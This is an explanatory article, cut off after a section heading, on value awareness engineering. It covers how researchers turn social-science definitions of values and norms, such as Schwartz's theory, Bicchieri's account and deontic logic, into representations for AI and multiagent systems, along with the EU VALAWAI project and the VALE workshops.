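# Value awareness engineering: turning social-science definitions of values into working systems

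## What value awareness engineering sets out to build

Value awareness engineering is a field of artificial intelligence in which researchers try to build systems that represent human values explicitly, act in keeping with them and explain behaviour in terms of them. A value here is an abstract idea of what is desirable, such as fairness or security, that guides the choices of a person or group. Spanish research groups and their European partners conduct most of this research. Many of the researchers have a background in multiagent systems, in which several people or programs each act on their own decisions.

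*Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) describes a typical project, a tool under development with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. When a doctor is considering an action, the tool gives feedback on how well the action fits four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. A treatment that prolongs life against the patient's wishes might do well on beneficence but badly on autonomy, and the doctor would see both results before acting.

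Osman requires a value-aware AI system to identify and understand a human being's value system, abide by it, and use it to explain both its own behaviour and the behaviour of others. The AI researcher Luc Steels uses the term more loosely. In *Values, Norms and AI* (2024), Steels calls a system value-aware if it contains a formal representation of the values that govern its behaviour or the behaviour it expects from users. Steels compares this with a person who knows the rule about red traffic lights but goes through one because they are in a hurry and see no cars. That person is aware of the norm but not aligned with it. A medical system that fully represented patient autonomy but still overrode it could therefore be value-aware in Steels's sense, but not in Osman's, which requires it to abide by that value.

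### The basic concepts

*On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, by Noriega and Plaza, uses a city's water supply to show how engineers might build values into a simulation of public policy. The same example can illustrate most of the vocabulary.

An *agent* is a person or program that chooses its own actions. Each household in the simulation is an agent because it decides for itself whether to install a water-saving device. The households, the utility companies and the city government together form a *multiagent system*. A *norm*, such as a sanitation standard for new housing, is a rule or shared expectation about behaviour in a group, usually backed by approval, reward or sanction. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) summarises the social-science literature as distinguishing norms, which define the expected conduct in a specific context, from values, which are fairly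 abstract and hold across situations.

A program cannot compute with a value such as sustainability until the value has a *grounding*, a test or measure that gives it meaning in one domain. Noriega and Plaza ground sustainability in a target for average water use per person. The same value can need different groundings in different domains. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) give the example of gender equality, which means equal recognition for equal work in the workplace and an even division of domestic tasks at home.

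A *value system* is a set of values and how important each is to one person or group. Suppose a new shower head scores 0.9 on sustainability and 0.3 on comfort, while the old one scores 0.2 and 0.8. A household that gives sustainability a weight of 0.7 and comfort 0.3 gets totals of 0.72 for the new shower head and 0.38 for the old. Its neighbour, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, gets 0.42 and 0.68 and keeps the old one. The two households agree on all four scores, so they share a grounding and differ only in their value systems.

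Researchers disagree about how much people share an understanding of a value. Montes and colleagues allow each agent its own grounding of the same value. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) assume that members of a society largely agree on what a value means in a given domain but differ in how much weight they give it.

### Three pillars and four capabilities

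Osman turns the definition into a research programme with three parts: learning human values and representing them formally, aligning agents and multiagent systems with them, and explaining behaviour in terms of those values. VALAWAI, an EU-funded project that Osman's institute coordinates, uses nearly the same definition but lists four technical capabilities. The two lists correspond as follows.

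| What the definition requires | Osman's pillar | VALAWAI's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and understand a value system | Learn and represent values | Value acquisition; value representation and reasoning |
| Abide by it | Align agents and multiagent systems | Value alignment |
| Explain behaviour in terms of it | Provide value-based explanations | Value-based explainability |

VALAWAI's *Value Awareness* defines acquisition as capturing what stakeholders (the people who use a system or are affected by it) value in a given context, from data, their explicit input or both. Representation and reasoning means putting those values into a form that lets a program, for instance, detect conflicts between them. Separating the two is useful because either can fail alone. For example, engineers may encode the wrong values in correct logic.

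The lists also differ on alignment. VALAWAI's list includes mechanisms that *assess* whether behaviour fits the preferred values, with autonomous action as one possible use alongside monitoring, giving advice and working out which values a person or an existing norm already serves. Osman's second pillar includes making the decisions and designing the norms. Osman calls research on the third pillar, value-based explanation, underdeveloped.

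VALAWAI's rule is that deciding on value systems is "a strictly human prerogative", and an AI system can only adopt the value systems that its stakeholders provide. The project's original objective, published in the EU's research database CORDIS as *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, was bolder. Value-aware AI was to perform the same function as human moral consciousness. It would acquire and maintain a value system, use it to judge actions, and be aware of its users' value systems.

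The rule is hard to follow in practice. VALAWAI's own goals include systems that help individuals decide how their values should evolve and help groups deliberate on shared ones, and Osman's roadmap includes software that merges individual value systems into a collective one. Some merging methods have a setting that ranges from maximizing total satisfaction to spreading it as fairly as possible. Whoever picks the setting decides part of the result, and that person may be an engineer whom no stakeholder chose.

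Steels also worries about technocratic control. Parliaments leave laws partly ambiguous so that courts can adapt them as society changes, and a value written into software may lack that flexibility. Steels advises against rushing value-aware AI into real-world use before researchers know how to preserve this flexibility and respect privacy and self-determination.

### How the aim differs from preference training and from design methods

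Developers of language models commonly collect human judgements on a model's answers and tune the model towards the answers people prefer. This brings people's values into the model, but only implicitly, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out. The training yields no component labelled "fairness" and no figure for how much fairness counts. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same objection to programs that learn by imitating people, whose behaviour nobody can explain in terms of the ethical principles behind it. Developers can also influence a generative model's values by selecting its training data. Steels writes that this is the only way, which overstates the case because tuning on human judgements is another. Neither method produces an explicit representation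 of values.

The two approaches share much of their mathematics. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula common in preference training that converts the scores of two options into the probability that a person prefers one of them. Ordinary preference training fits a single score to each option. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead start from a list of named values and use comparisons of which option aligns better with each value and which one the person prefers overall. From these they fit a separate scoring function for each value and a set of weights for each group of people. An engineer can then read the weights, or swap one group's weights for another's without changing what the values mean.

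Making values explicit requires somebody to name the relevant ones beforehand, and a value missing from the list gets no weight. Hand-written groundings are also easy to get wrong, which is why these researchers turned to learning.

Value sensitive design is an established method in which designers investigate what stakeholders value and shape a technology accordingly. Montes and colleagues object that a human designer crafts the norms by hand, outside the multiagent system. They want people to define the values and the agents to evaluate and adjust the norms. Research on value sensitive design continues separately. CAIS (2026), a German research centre, reported on an article by Christina Cociancig and Hendrik Heuer about applying it to AI more methodically.

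The engineering association IEEE (2021) issued IEEE 7000, a standard that gives organisations processes for considering ethical values during system design. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), who both belonged to the group that wrote the standard, explain how it works in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*. A specialist called a Value Lead guides the team as it gathers values from a broad group of stakeholders. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank these values. The team then turns each value into requirements and records the chain from value to system feature in a Value Register.

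One example is an app that tracks the location of older customers in a fashion shop. Students who had read a standard list of values named privacy as the main ethical issue. Other students, who had not seen the list, visited the shop, talked to customers and found that helpfulness mattered most. Helpfulness was then defined as quick access to staff and implemented as a large green help button. People did all the reasoning about values, so the finished app needs the button and the location data but no representation of helpfulness.

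This approach can cover far more values than a program could easily handle. Students who examined a Viennese telemedicine start-up listed 63 values that its platform might promote and 54 possible violations, whereas the Barcelona hospital tool works with four principles. A value-aware system could add judgement during operation, in situations that its designers did not foresee. The two approaches overlap, though. Noriega and Plaza work in value awareness engineering but treat value alignment as a design problem, in which people choose and interpret the values before embedding them in agents or in the rules that govern those agents.

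### From machine ethics to the VALE workshops

Researchers in machine ethics had long tried to build artificial moral agents, programs that can reason morally. According to Montes and colleagues, they mostly used values as labels that a programmer attaches to actions or plans, or as fixed limits on what an agent may do. They also tended to leave out other agents and the norms that all the agents share.

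A second line of research, agreement technologies, supplied the social side. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings first used the term in the early 2000s for a combination of multiagent techniques, and Carles Sierra developed the idea in a Spanish project and later in a European research network. In Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' account, agents first need a common understanding of terms. Norms and organisations then limit which agreements are valid, agents reach an agreement through argumentation and negotiation, and trust mechanisms track whether the parties honour it. This scheme does not guarantee that an agreement is morally acceptable, and value awareness is a proposed remedy.

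Nieves Montes, Nardine Osman, Carles Sierra and Marija Slavkovik combined the two lines in a February 2023 paper. They argued that an agent with an explicit grounding of its values can judge a norm by the outcomes it encourages, and that a group of such agents can then settle on norms through voting, argumentation or negotiation. They presented a vision without experiments, and left open whose values to use and how to elicit them.

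By then funding had arrived through "Awareness Inside", a call the European Innovation Council opened in June 2021. Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues (2024) describe the eight selected projects in *Awareness in robotics*. The projects define awareness in very different ways, and some bring it close to consciousness. VALAWAI, one of the eight, adopted a modest definition, in which a system represents the values and norms relevant to a situation and uses them to make, recommend and justify decisions. The European Innovation Council contributes €3,926,432 to the project. The Hospital del Mar Medical Research Institute (2022) announced that the project would last four years and that nearly €950,000 would go to the institute and its hospital. The Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) of the Spanish National Research Council coordinates VALAWAI, and the project's *Acknowledgements*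 lists the other partners as the Italian Institute of Technology, Ghent University, Sony and Studio Stelluti. The partners work on social media, social robots and medical decisions. In 2026, with the project near its end, the European Innovation Council's *VALAWAI* still listed validation in real-world settings among the next steps.

The Spanish project VAE ran in parallel, funded by Spain and the EU's NextGenerationEU programme. It had three coordinated parts. One supported Osman's group in Barcelona, another supported Holgado-Sánchez's group at Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid, and the third, VAE-VADEM, supported work such as *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026). A newer Spanish project, EVASAI, now funds some of the same researchers.

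The community meets at the VALE workshops, short for "value engineering". VALE 2023 was held in Kraków on 30 September 2023, and Steels's introduction to the proceedings covers 16 papers, with applications from taxi scheduling to military decisions. The October 2024 meeting in Santiago de Compostela also led to 16 papers, published in *Value Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For the October 2025 meeting in Bologna, the editors accepted 15 of 19 submissions, according to the publisher's description of *Value Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The workshops are small and, judging by that acceptance rate, seem to be more a forum for work in progress than a strict filter.

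The fourth workshop, VALE 2026, was part of the IJCAI-ECAI conference in Bremen in August 2026. It featured Mark Neerincx of Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO, who studies ways of dividing moral decisions between people and machines, and dialogue agents that build up a memory of a user's values. The call for papers, *Value Engineering in AI (VALE Track)*, suggests a change of interest. In 2023 the organisers asked for work on "value and norm" representation, learning, agreement and conflict. The 2026 list of topics drops norms and adds generative AI, physical AI, participatory design and how people perceive value-aligned systems.

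### The implementation gap

Every system in this field computes something narrower than the value it names. The *implementation gap* is the difference between what a definition says a value is and what the running system computes. Montes and colleagues define gender equality at work in terms of both salary and career advancement, while Osman mentions a check on the gender pay gap when explaining how an equation can represent the same value. If a company pays men and women identically at every grade but never promotes a woman, a program that compares pay within each grade correctly finds a gap of zero and gives the company full marks for gender equality, even though it measured only pay. Such gaps can arise when researchers choose a definition, write it as a formula, learn its content from a limited group of people, or derive norms from the result. A doctor who reads that a treatment "promotes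 autonomy" needs to know how much of the patient's autonomy the program measured.

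## Choosing a definition of values and norms

An engineer's choice of definition determines what the program has to store, so gaps between the social science and the system can appear before anyone writes a formula. The social sciences offer many definitions of values, with little agreement among them. In 1951 the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn complained that writers treated values as attitudes, motivations, objects, measurable quantities, customs and relationships. In 2000 the psychologist Meg Rohan reviewed the field and called its inconsistency over definitions "epidemic". *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) quotes both complaints, then compares ten definitions to find common ground for a formal model.

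### What each definition asks a program to store

Kluckhohn defines a value as a conception of the desirable that influences how its holder selects among the available ways, means and ends of action. The holder can be a person or a group, and the conception can be implicit. A program built on this definition needs a record of who holds the value and which options were open at the time. It cannot rely only on asking people, since they may hold values they have never put into words. Kluckhohn also separates the value from the thing valued. According to the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, the sociologists Thomas and Znaniecki had earlier used "social value" for the thing itself, so a coin could be a value once it had meaning for a group's activity.

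The psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value in 1973 as an enduring belief that a way of behaving or an end state is preferable to its opposite. A system built on this definition would start by storing comparisons, such as honesty over dishonesty. That comparison does not show whether honesty matters more than kindness. Rokeach collected this information separately, using a questionnaire that asked people to rank two lists of 18 values.

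Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, includes ranking in his definition of values: each person orders their values by importance. A program that records that someone values security, but not how security ranks among their other values, therefore captures only part of the definition. Schwartz also defines values as holding across situations, so a person has the same basic ranking at work, at home and in politics.

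Kurt Lewin wrote that values such as fairness guide what people do and are not goals they try to reach. A household robot given the goal "chores are fairly divided" could drop it once this week's chores are even. On Lewin's view, fairness remains a standard for every later choice, so the robot's program needs a way to judge options, not just a target state.

The sociologist Pat Duffy Hutcheon excluded ideals, norms, desired objects and espoused beliefs about the good from the definition of values, leaving "operating criteria for action". An engineer who accepts this definition has to infer a hospital's values from its decisions rather than its mission statement. Batya Friedman and colleagues, who developed value sensitive design, define a value more broadly as whatever a person or group considers important in life. This definition is easy to use in a workshop with stakeholders, but it doesn't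 rank values or link them to action, and it includes objects such as a family home along with principles such as honesty.

| Definition | Who holds the value | What the value is about | Ordering | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kluckhohn | A person or group | Ways, means and ends of action | None stated | The options available |
| Rokeach | A person | Conduct or end states | Each against its opposite | Stable over time |
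| Schwartz | A person or culture | Desirable goals | Each against all the others | The same across situations |
| Lewin | A person | Behaviour, never a state to reach | None stated | Each choice the value guides |
| Hutcheon | Not stated | Action | None stated | Not stated |
| Friedman | A person or group | Anything important in life | None stated | Not stated |

Osman and d'Inverno start from a point on which most theorists agree, that values guide behaviour by marking actions or outcomes as desirable for individuals or groups. They take no side on whether values are beliefs, principles or convictions. Their value taxonomy defines each value by conditions that a program can check. These conditions describe desirable states of the world, which fits Schwartz's view of values better than Lewin's.

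Rohan's review also separates several concepts that a programmer could store in one variable. The noun "value" means a standard, while the verb "to value" means to judge something by one's standards. A *personal* value system holds someone's own priorities, a *social* one holds that person's beliefs about other people's priorities, and a *cultural* one holds the priorities a group promotes. A mediation program for two neighbours might need five records: each neighbour's priorities, each neighbour's beliefs about the other's priorities, and the priorities their street promotes. Rohan found no consensus on how to determine a group's priorities. They could be the average of the members' priorities or whatever the leaders believe the group should value.

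Rohan also warned about ideologies, the value-laden language people use to justify decisions. Someone skilled in rhetoric can connect almost any choice to almost any set of priorities. Value-based explanations could likewise justify nearly any decision if the software picks the value after deciding.

### Schwartz's theory of basic values

According to Osman and d'Inverno, Schwartz's view of values has become a reference in artificial intelligence and multiagent research. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, lists five features that all values share:

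- Values are beliefs tied to emotion.
- They refer to desirable goals.
- They go beyond specific actions and situations, unlike norms and attitudes.
- They serve as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events.
- People order them by relative importance.

Schwartz's *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), written for the European Social Survey, adds a sixth feature: the relative importance of the relevant values guides action. For example, attending church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. To predict whether someone attends, a researcher needs to know how important both sets of values are to that person. Value-aware software usually keeps the goals, standards and ordering from Schwartz's definition but leaves out the link to emotion. Osman and d'Inverno leave that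 link for future research.

Schwartz derives the content of values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for instance, follows from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others and disrupt the group. The original theory has ten values, and the refined version that Schwartz and colleagues introduced in 2012 has 19. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) shows how the two lists correspond.

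| Value | Central goal | Refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Unchanged |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Unchanged |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Unchanged |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
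| Conformity | Restraint from harming others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural or religious customs | Unchanged |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Dependability; caring |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; tolerance; nature |

The refined list also adds *face* (protecting one's public image) between power and security, and *humility* between the conservation values and those concerned with others' welfare.

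The ten values form a circle in roughly the order of the table, whose two ends, universalism and self-direction, sit next to each other. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, while values across the circle conflict. Achievement lies beside power because seeking personal success is compatible with seeking status. It lies across from benevolence because seeking personal success often gets in the way of helping others. Two broad oppositions summarise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence (concern for others' welfare).

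Researchers test the structure by asking many people to rate specific values and correlating the ratings. They then use multidimensional scaling to draw a map on which values with similar patterns of ratings lie close together. Schwartz's survey proposal reports such analyses for 210 samples from 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents. People differed widely in their priorities, but the same pattern of oppositions recurred across the samples.

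The theory also predicts that if a behaviour correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the other values will fall steadily in both directions around the circle. A departure from this pattern suggests that some other motive also influences the behaviour.

Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide into as many values as they find useful, so neither ten nor 19 is a natural count. This complicates the common practice of giving a program a list of values with separate weights. Conformity and tradition overlap, so the program may credit deference to elders twice. Separate weights also let an engineer create a simulated person who values power and universalism most, a combination that is unlikely under the theory.

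Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, is narrower than Schwartz's theory. It explains moral judgements by intuitive concerns, originally five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each is paired with its violation (fairness with cheating, for example). The theory suits a program that has to recognise moral praise or condemnation in a text. It leaves out pleasure, achievement and novelty, which Schwartz includes because people pursue them whether or not they consider them moral. Steels lists all five moral pairs beside security, freedom and wealth as examples of values. An engineer who copied that list would mix two theories with different purposes.

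### Measuring what matters to a person

In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 abstract items, such as "equality (equal opportunity for all)", as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from −1, "opposed to my values", to 7, "of supreme importance". Pretests showed that most people consider most values at least mildly important, so Schwartz put more steps at the top of the scale. The score for each value is the average rating of its items.

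Abstract terms are difficult for children and people with little schooling, so Schwartz designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short portraits of people, such as "It is important to him to be rich", and answer the question "How much like you is this person?" The six possible answers run from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The portraits describe goals rather than character traits, because people can value creativity without being creative.

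The European Social Survey has used a short version with 21 portraits. The scoring rules from GESIS, a German social-science institute, assign three portraits to universalism and two to every other value. Such short scales are noisy. In Schwartz's 2021 comparison, their average reliability (how consistently a value's items go together, with 1 as the maximum) is 0.57, against 0.77 for the ten values in the newest questionnaire, which has 57 items.

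The evidence on whether the short version separates the ten values is mixed. Multidimensional scaling distinguished all ten in 79% of the samples Schwartz examined, compared with 44% for the 40-portrait version. But the short version was tested on samples of over 1,000 people from relatively developed countries, which gave it an advantage. *Operationalizing the theory of human values* (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, 2013) reports that initial tests with confirmatory factor analysis separated the ten values poorly. The survey now has a revised scale of 20 shorter, simpler items (Schwartz et al., 2025). Researchers have also begun to give such questionnaires to language models.

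People also use rating scales differently. Some call almost everything important, while others stay near the middle. Schwartz's remedy is to correct for each person's mean rating, since trade-offs between values are what guide behaviour. The simplest correction is *centring*:

centred score = rating of the value − the person's mean rating over all items

Suppose Ana and Ben answer a miniature questionnaire with one portrait for each of four values, scored from 1 to 6.

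| | Benevolence | Universalism | Security | Power | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, raw | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben, raw | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Ana, centred | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Ben, centred | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Ana rates security higher than Ben does, but it is Ben's top priority and only Ana's third. After centring, Ben has the higher security score. They give power the same raw rating, which is Ana's lowest and equals Ben's average.

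Centring discards the two people's means, 5 and 3, treating the gap between them as a difference in how they use the scale. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that the mean can carry information: values may guide Ben less. In five samples, people's means correlated almost perfectly (0.978 to 0.995) with the largest component of variation in the ratings, which accounted for 27% to 46% of the variance. Centring can also change results considerably. In a meta-analysis of 60 studies that Borg and Bardi cite, the correlation between power and agreeableness, a personality trait, was −0.25 with raw ratings and −0.57 with centred ones.

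Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, defends the correction, arguing that if values are by definition ranked against one another, relative scores match the definition. In Rudnev's simulation, centring also gave more accurate scores under some conditions. Relative scores suit a program that chooses between options for Ana, while raw scores may suit one that estimates how much she will care about the choice.

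However, centred scores make poor weights because they can treat a low priority as opposition. Ana's answer of 3 for power means "a little like me", which is mild approval. But if an engineer multiplied the effects of an action by the centred scores, an action that gave Ana some power and changed nothing else would score −2 per unit of power, worse than doing nothing.

### How well values predict behaviour

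A value-aware system that forecasts or explains what people do relies on a link between their stated values and their actions. *Basic Human Values* describes three studies of that link. In one, a laboratory game in Israel, 90 students divided money between themselves and an unnamed partner. Cooperating meant giving up the equivalent of €0.20 so that the partner would receive €0.80. Schwartz split the students at the median on benevolence and on power. Of the students high on benevolence and low on power, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other three groups. Students high on both values cooperated much less than those high on benevolence alone, which supports the claim that trade-offs between values guide action. With 90 students in four groups, though, the exact percentages are uncertain.

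The second study asked 2,849 adults from the Rome region how they had voted in Italy's 2001 election. Universalism correlated at −0.28 with voting for the centre-right and security at 0.20, while income, education, age and other background variables were all below 0.08. In the third study, of 1,244 French respondents, universalism correlated at 0.28 with the number of political acts they reported and security at −0.31. These correlations are respectable for social science, but one of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in behaviour. An engineer can reasonably use such scores to describe groups of voters, but would often be wrong if they used them to guess one person's vote.

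Correlations also leave the direction of influence open. *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) notes that reliance on self-reports raises persistent doubts about whether values cause behaviour, since people may lack insight into their values or give answers that please the questioner. Schwartz's survey proposal had already tried to answer the worry that people profess values without acting on them. It lists links with many kinds of behaviour, including consumer purchases, delinquency and choice of medical specialty, and cites evidence from Finland and Israel that a wish to look good does not distort the ratings. As evidence of causation, Schwartz cites experiments by Verplanken and Holland (2002) in which activating a value, by bringing it to mind, changed what people did. A value that people rate highly may still have no effect if nothing in the situation activates it.

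*From Value- to Norm-sensitive Design*, a 2022 engineering paper, raises a broader objection. It argues that designers should study norms instead of values, because values predict behaviour reasonably well in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies such as Denmark but much less well elsewhere. It also argues that values are poor at identifying cultural groups. The measured values of mainland Chinese, Hong Kong Chinese and Singaporean Chinese are closer to those of people in Zimbabwe, Israel and Malaysia, respectively, than to one another.

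Schwartz's three studies come from Israel, Italy and France, so they cannot show whether prediction from values works equally well everywhere. The wider list of supporting research adds some evidence from outside the West, including China, Hong Kong, Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela, but most of its countries are European, so it does not show this either.

The evidence for the criticism is also weak. The paper cites one study for the claim that predictive power varies by culture, co-written by Schwartz and titled *Helping strangers is lower in Embedded cultures*. Embeddedness is one of Schwartz's measures of a culture's values, so judging by its title, the study links values to behaviour at the level of whole societies. The comparison of Chinese groups is also less damaging than it looks. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that individuals differ substantially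 but that most societies have a similar average ranking, so small differences determine which two countries count as closest.

*From Value- to Norm-sensitive Design* gives sounder practical advice. It recommends building prototypes early and watching people use them in their normal surroundings, because people are often wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. It also suggests checking how "tight" a culture is, meaning how many norms it has and how strictly people enforce them. Singapore and Brazil are both collectivist in their values, but Singapore is tight and Brazil is loose. Where norms are strict, they may predict behaviour better than a person's priorities do.

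### Norms as expectations, rules and obligations

Norms also have competing definitions, and three are especially useful to engineers. A train's quiet carriage, where passengers must not make phone calls, can illustrate all three.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm through expectations. A passenger in a quiet train carriage follows the norm because she believes that enough other passengers keep quiet, and that enough of them think she ought to and may disapprove if she does not. Her preference for keeping quiet depends on both beliefs. If half the carriage starts making phone calls, she may start too, and the norm can collapse even though the sign asking for quiet is still there. A program that uses this definition has to represent what each agent believes about the others, which group those beliefs concern, and how many people in it are enough for the agent to follow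 the norm.

In 1995, Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, who studied institutions, proposed a grammar for written and unwritten rules. A full rule has five parts: whom it covers (passengers), whether they may, must or must not do something (must not), the action (make calls), the conditions (in the quiet carriage) and the consequence of a breach (or else pay €50). Without the "or else", the statement is a norm in their terminology. If the "must not" is also missing, it only describes a shared strategy, as in "passengers make no calls in the quiet carriage". This format is easy to store as a record with five fields, but it doesn't include whether anyone believes in the rule or follows it.

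Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, represents norms as formulas. If *c* stands for "the passenger makes a call", then O(¬*c*) means the passenger ought not to call. An action is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it, so P(*c*), "the passenger may call", is equivalent to ¬O(¬*c*). The formulas O(¬*c*) and *c* can both be true, and together they describe a violation. A program can therefore derive which rules apply, find conflicts between them and detect violations.

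Standard deontic logic has trouble specifying what should happen after a breach. In this logic, something is obligatory if it holds in every ideal situation, and in an ideal quiet carriage nobody makes phone calls. "If you call, speak softly" then holds in every ideal situation, but only because nobody calls, and "If you call, shout" holds for the same reason. A value-aware program that has to respond sensibly to violations needs one of the other systems logicians have developed for such cases.

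Engineers often reduce a norm to rewards and punishments, because planning and learning algorithms work with numbers. Suppose a call is worth €10 to a passenger, the fine is €50 and inspectors catch one caller in ten. The expected fine is €5, so calling has a net value of €5 and the program calls. It would also call if the railway sold permission for €5, because the calculation doesn't record whether an amount is a penalty or a price. The program therefore cannot explain that it did something forbidden. The calculation also leaves out Bicchieri's conditions, since it gives the same result whether every passenger keeps quiet or none does.

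The defence of this reduction is that engineers can add more terms. Crawford and Ostrom represented the pressure people feel to follow a norm as amounts added to or subtracted from their payoffs. If breaking the rule also makes the passenger feel guilt equivalent to losing €8, her total becomes 10 − 5 − 8 = −3 and she keeps quiet. That may be enough to predict behaviour. *From Value- to Norm-sensitive Design* describes norms as intrinsically motivating rules that people internalise through sanctions, and the guilt term at least approximates this. But it doesn't represent the rule's purpose, which is to let others rest, or explain why a call for an ambulance should be an exception. To do that, the program has to store the rule, its conditions and the value behind it separately from the payoff.

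### A universal list or the stakeholders' own values

An engineer who has settled on a definition still needs a list of values. One option is Schwartz's ten, which have support from 82 countries according to *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values*. Questionnaires for them exist in dozens of languages, and results can be compared across projects. Researchers in 18 countries also added locally important items that they thought might be missing, and these behaved statistically like items from the ten values, which suggests the list is broad. Earlier lists had less support. Schwartz (1994) quotes Rokeach's admission that nobody could yet claim his 36 values were comprehensive and universal, and Schwartz later pointed out that they omitted tradition and power.

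A list of values that people draw up for one situation can reflect temporary concerns. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart measured "materialist" values with a question about national priorities that included "fighting rising prices". When other researchers replaced this item with "creating more jobs", the number of people classed as materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. A hospital that elicited its staff's values during an epidemic might likewise record a temporary alarm about safety as a lasting priority.

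Osman and d'Inverno nevertheless prefer to elicit values from stakeholders because, they argue, new technologies bring new values and communities differ in the values they hold. In their fieldwork, firefighters in Costa Rica held categorically different values from firefighters in Catalonia. Osman and d'Inverno also expect values and their meanings to change with context, whereas Schwartz claims that values hold across situations. Schwartz does allow that people's priorities at work may vary around their general ones, and that researchers can adapt the questionnaires to a specific setting.

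Broad categories can also hide a conflict that a system has to resolve. A plan to build social housing on a wetland sets equality against the protection of nature, but the ten-value list puts both under universalism. The 19-value list separates them. Labels can mislead as well. The principle of beneficence is closer to Schwartz's universalism than to his benevolence, though a programmer at the Barcelona hospital might match it with benevolence because the words are similar. Benevolence concerns people with whom one is in frequent contact, while a doctor owes beneficence even to a stranger who arrives by ambulance.

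There is a stronger case for eliciting stakeholders' values first and then using the universal list to check for omissions. People who start from a list may overlook what stakeholders care about most, as in the fashion-shop exercise. But elicitation alone can also miss important values. For example, a group of doctors may never mention tradition even though it matters to their patients. Schwartz concedes that nobody can test definitively whether any list is complete, and that it is unknown whether his theory applies to isolated tribal groups.

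### Values people hold and values that are justified

All the methods so far show what people value, but not whether they should value it. *From Value- to Norm-sensitive Design* makes this its first objection to value sensitive design. It cites the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between social acceptability (people accept a technology) and ethical acceptability (the technology deserves acceptance).

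Some values that people hold would clearly be dangerous as instructions for a system. Schwartz's list includes power, which he defines partly as dominance over people, because people pursue it. In his theory, "desirable" means desirable to the person who holds the value, whether or not the psychologist approves. Even values that sound harmless can hurt people. Among over 35,000 people in the European Social Survey, those who prioritized tradition and conformity tended to agree less that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. If members of an online community ranked these two values first, software that faithfully applied their priorities could drive gay members out. Steels adds that values may persist after the conditions that justified them have gone.

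One reason to build on the values people hold is that researchers can measure them, but have no comparable method for measuring whether values are justified. Another is political, since an engineer who replaces a community's values with better ones takes a decision that belongs to the community, and moral philosophers disagree about which values are better. The philosophers van de Poel and Royakkers try to combine held and justified values by counting as values only lasting convictions about what people should strive for in general, and not just for themselves, in order to lead a good life or realise a good society. This definition excludes a purely selfish wish for dominance but still allows a sincere belief that everyone should live by one group's religious customs.

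Limiting what people's values can do is more promising than defining values so that bad ones don't count. A project can treat basic rights and the law as limits that no weighting of values may override, and can count everyone the system affects as a stakeholder, including people the majority would leave out. Somebody still has to choose the limits, but Steels notes that legal norms at least go through careful vetting and public approval, whereas owners of current AI systems can change the values behind them at whim. *From Value- to Norm-sensitive Design* has no better answer to bad values. It grounds norms in the shared human need for cooperation, but a norm can help a majority cooperate in excluding a minority.

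Value-aware systems, as Osman defines them, must abide by the values they represent, so their developers have to set such limits before encoding the values. Under Steels's looser definition, a program could represent a community's hostility to some of its members and report it to the moderators without acting on it.

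## Writing a value as a goal, a function or a ranking

Once a project has settled whose values to represent, its engineers have to choose how to encode them. Researchers in value awareness engineering mostly encode a value as a label on an action or norm, a goal with a threshold, a function that scores states of the world, or a ranking of options.

| Form | Formal object | What people must supply | Typical failure |
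|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A set of value names for each action or norm | The names, chosen by judgement | Stays the same when the effects change |
| Goal with threshold | A degree of satisfaction from 0 to 1 and a minimum | A test for the goal and a minimum for each agent | Ignores differences above the minimum |
| Function | A number for each state of the world | A formula and the data it needs | The formula is narrower than the value |
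| Ranking | An order of the options for each value | Comparisons between options | Omits the size of the differences |

### Labels on actions and norms

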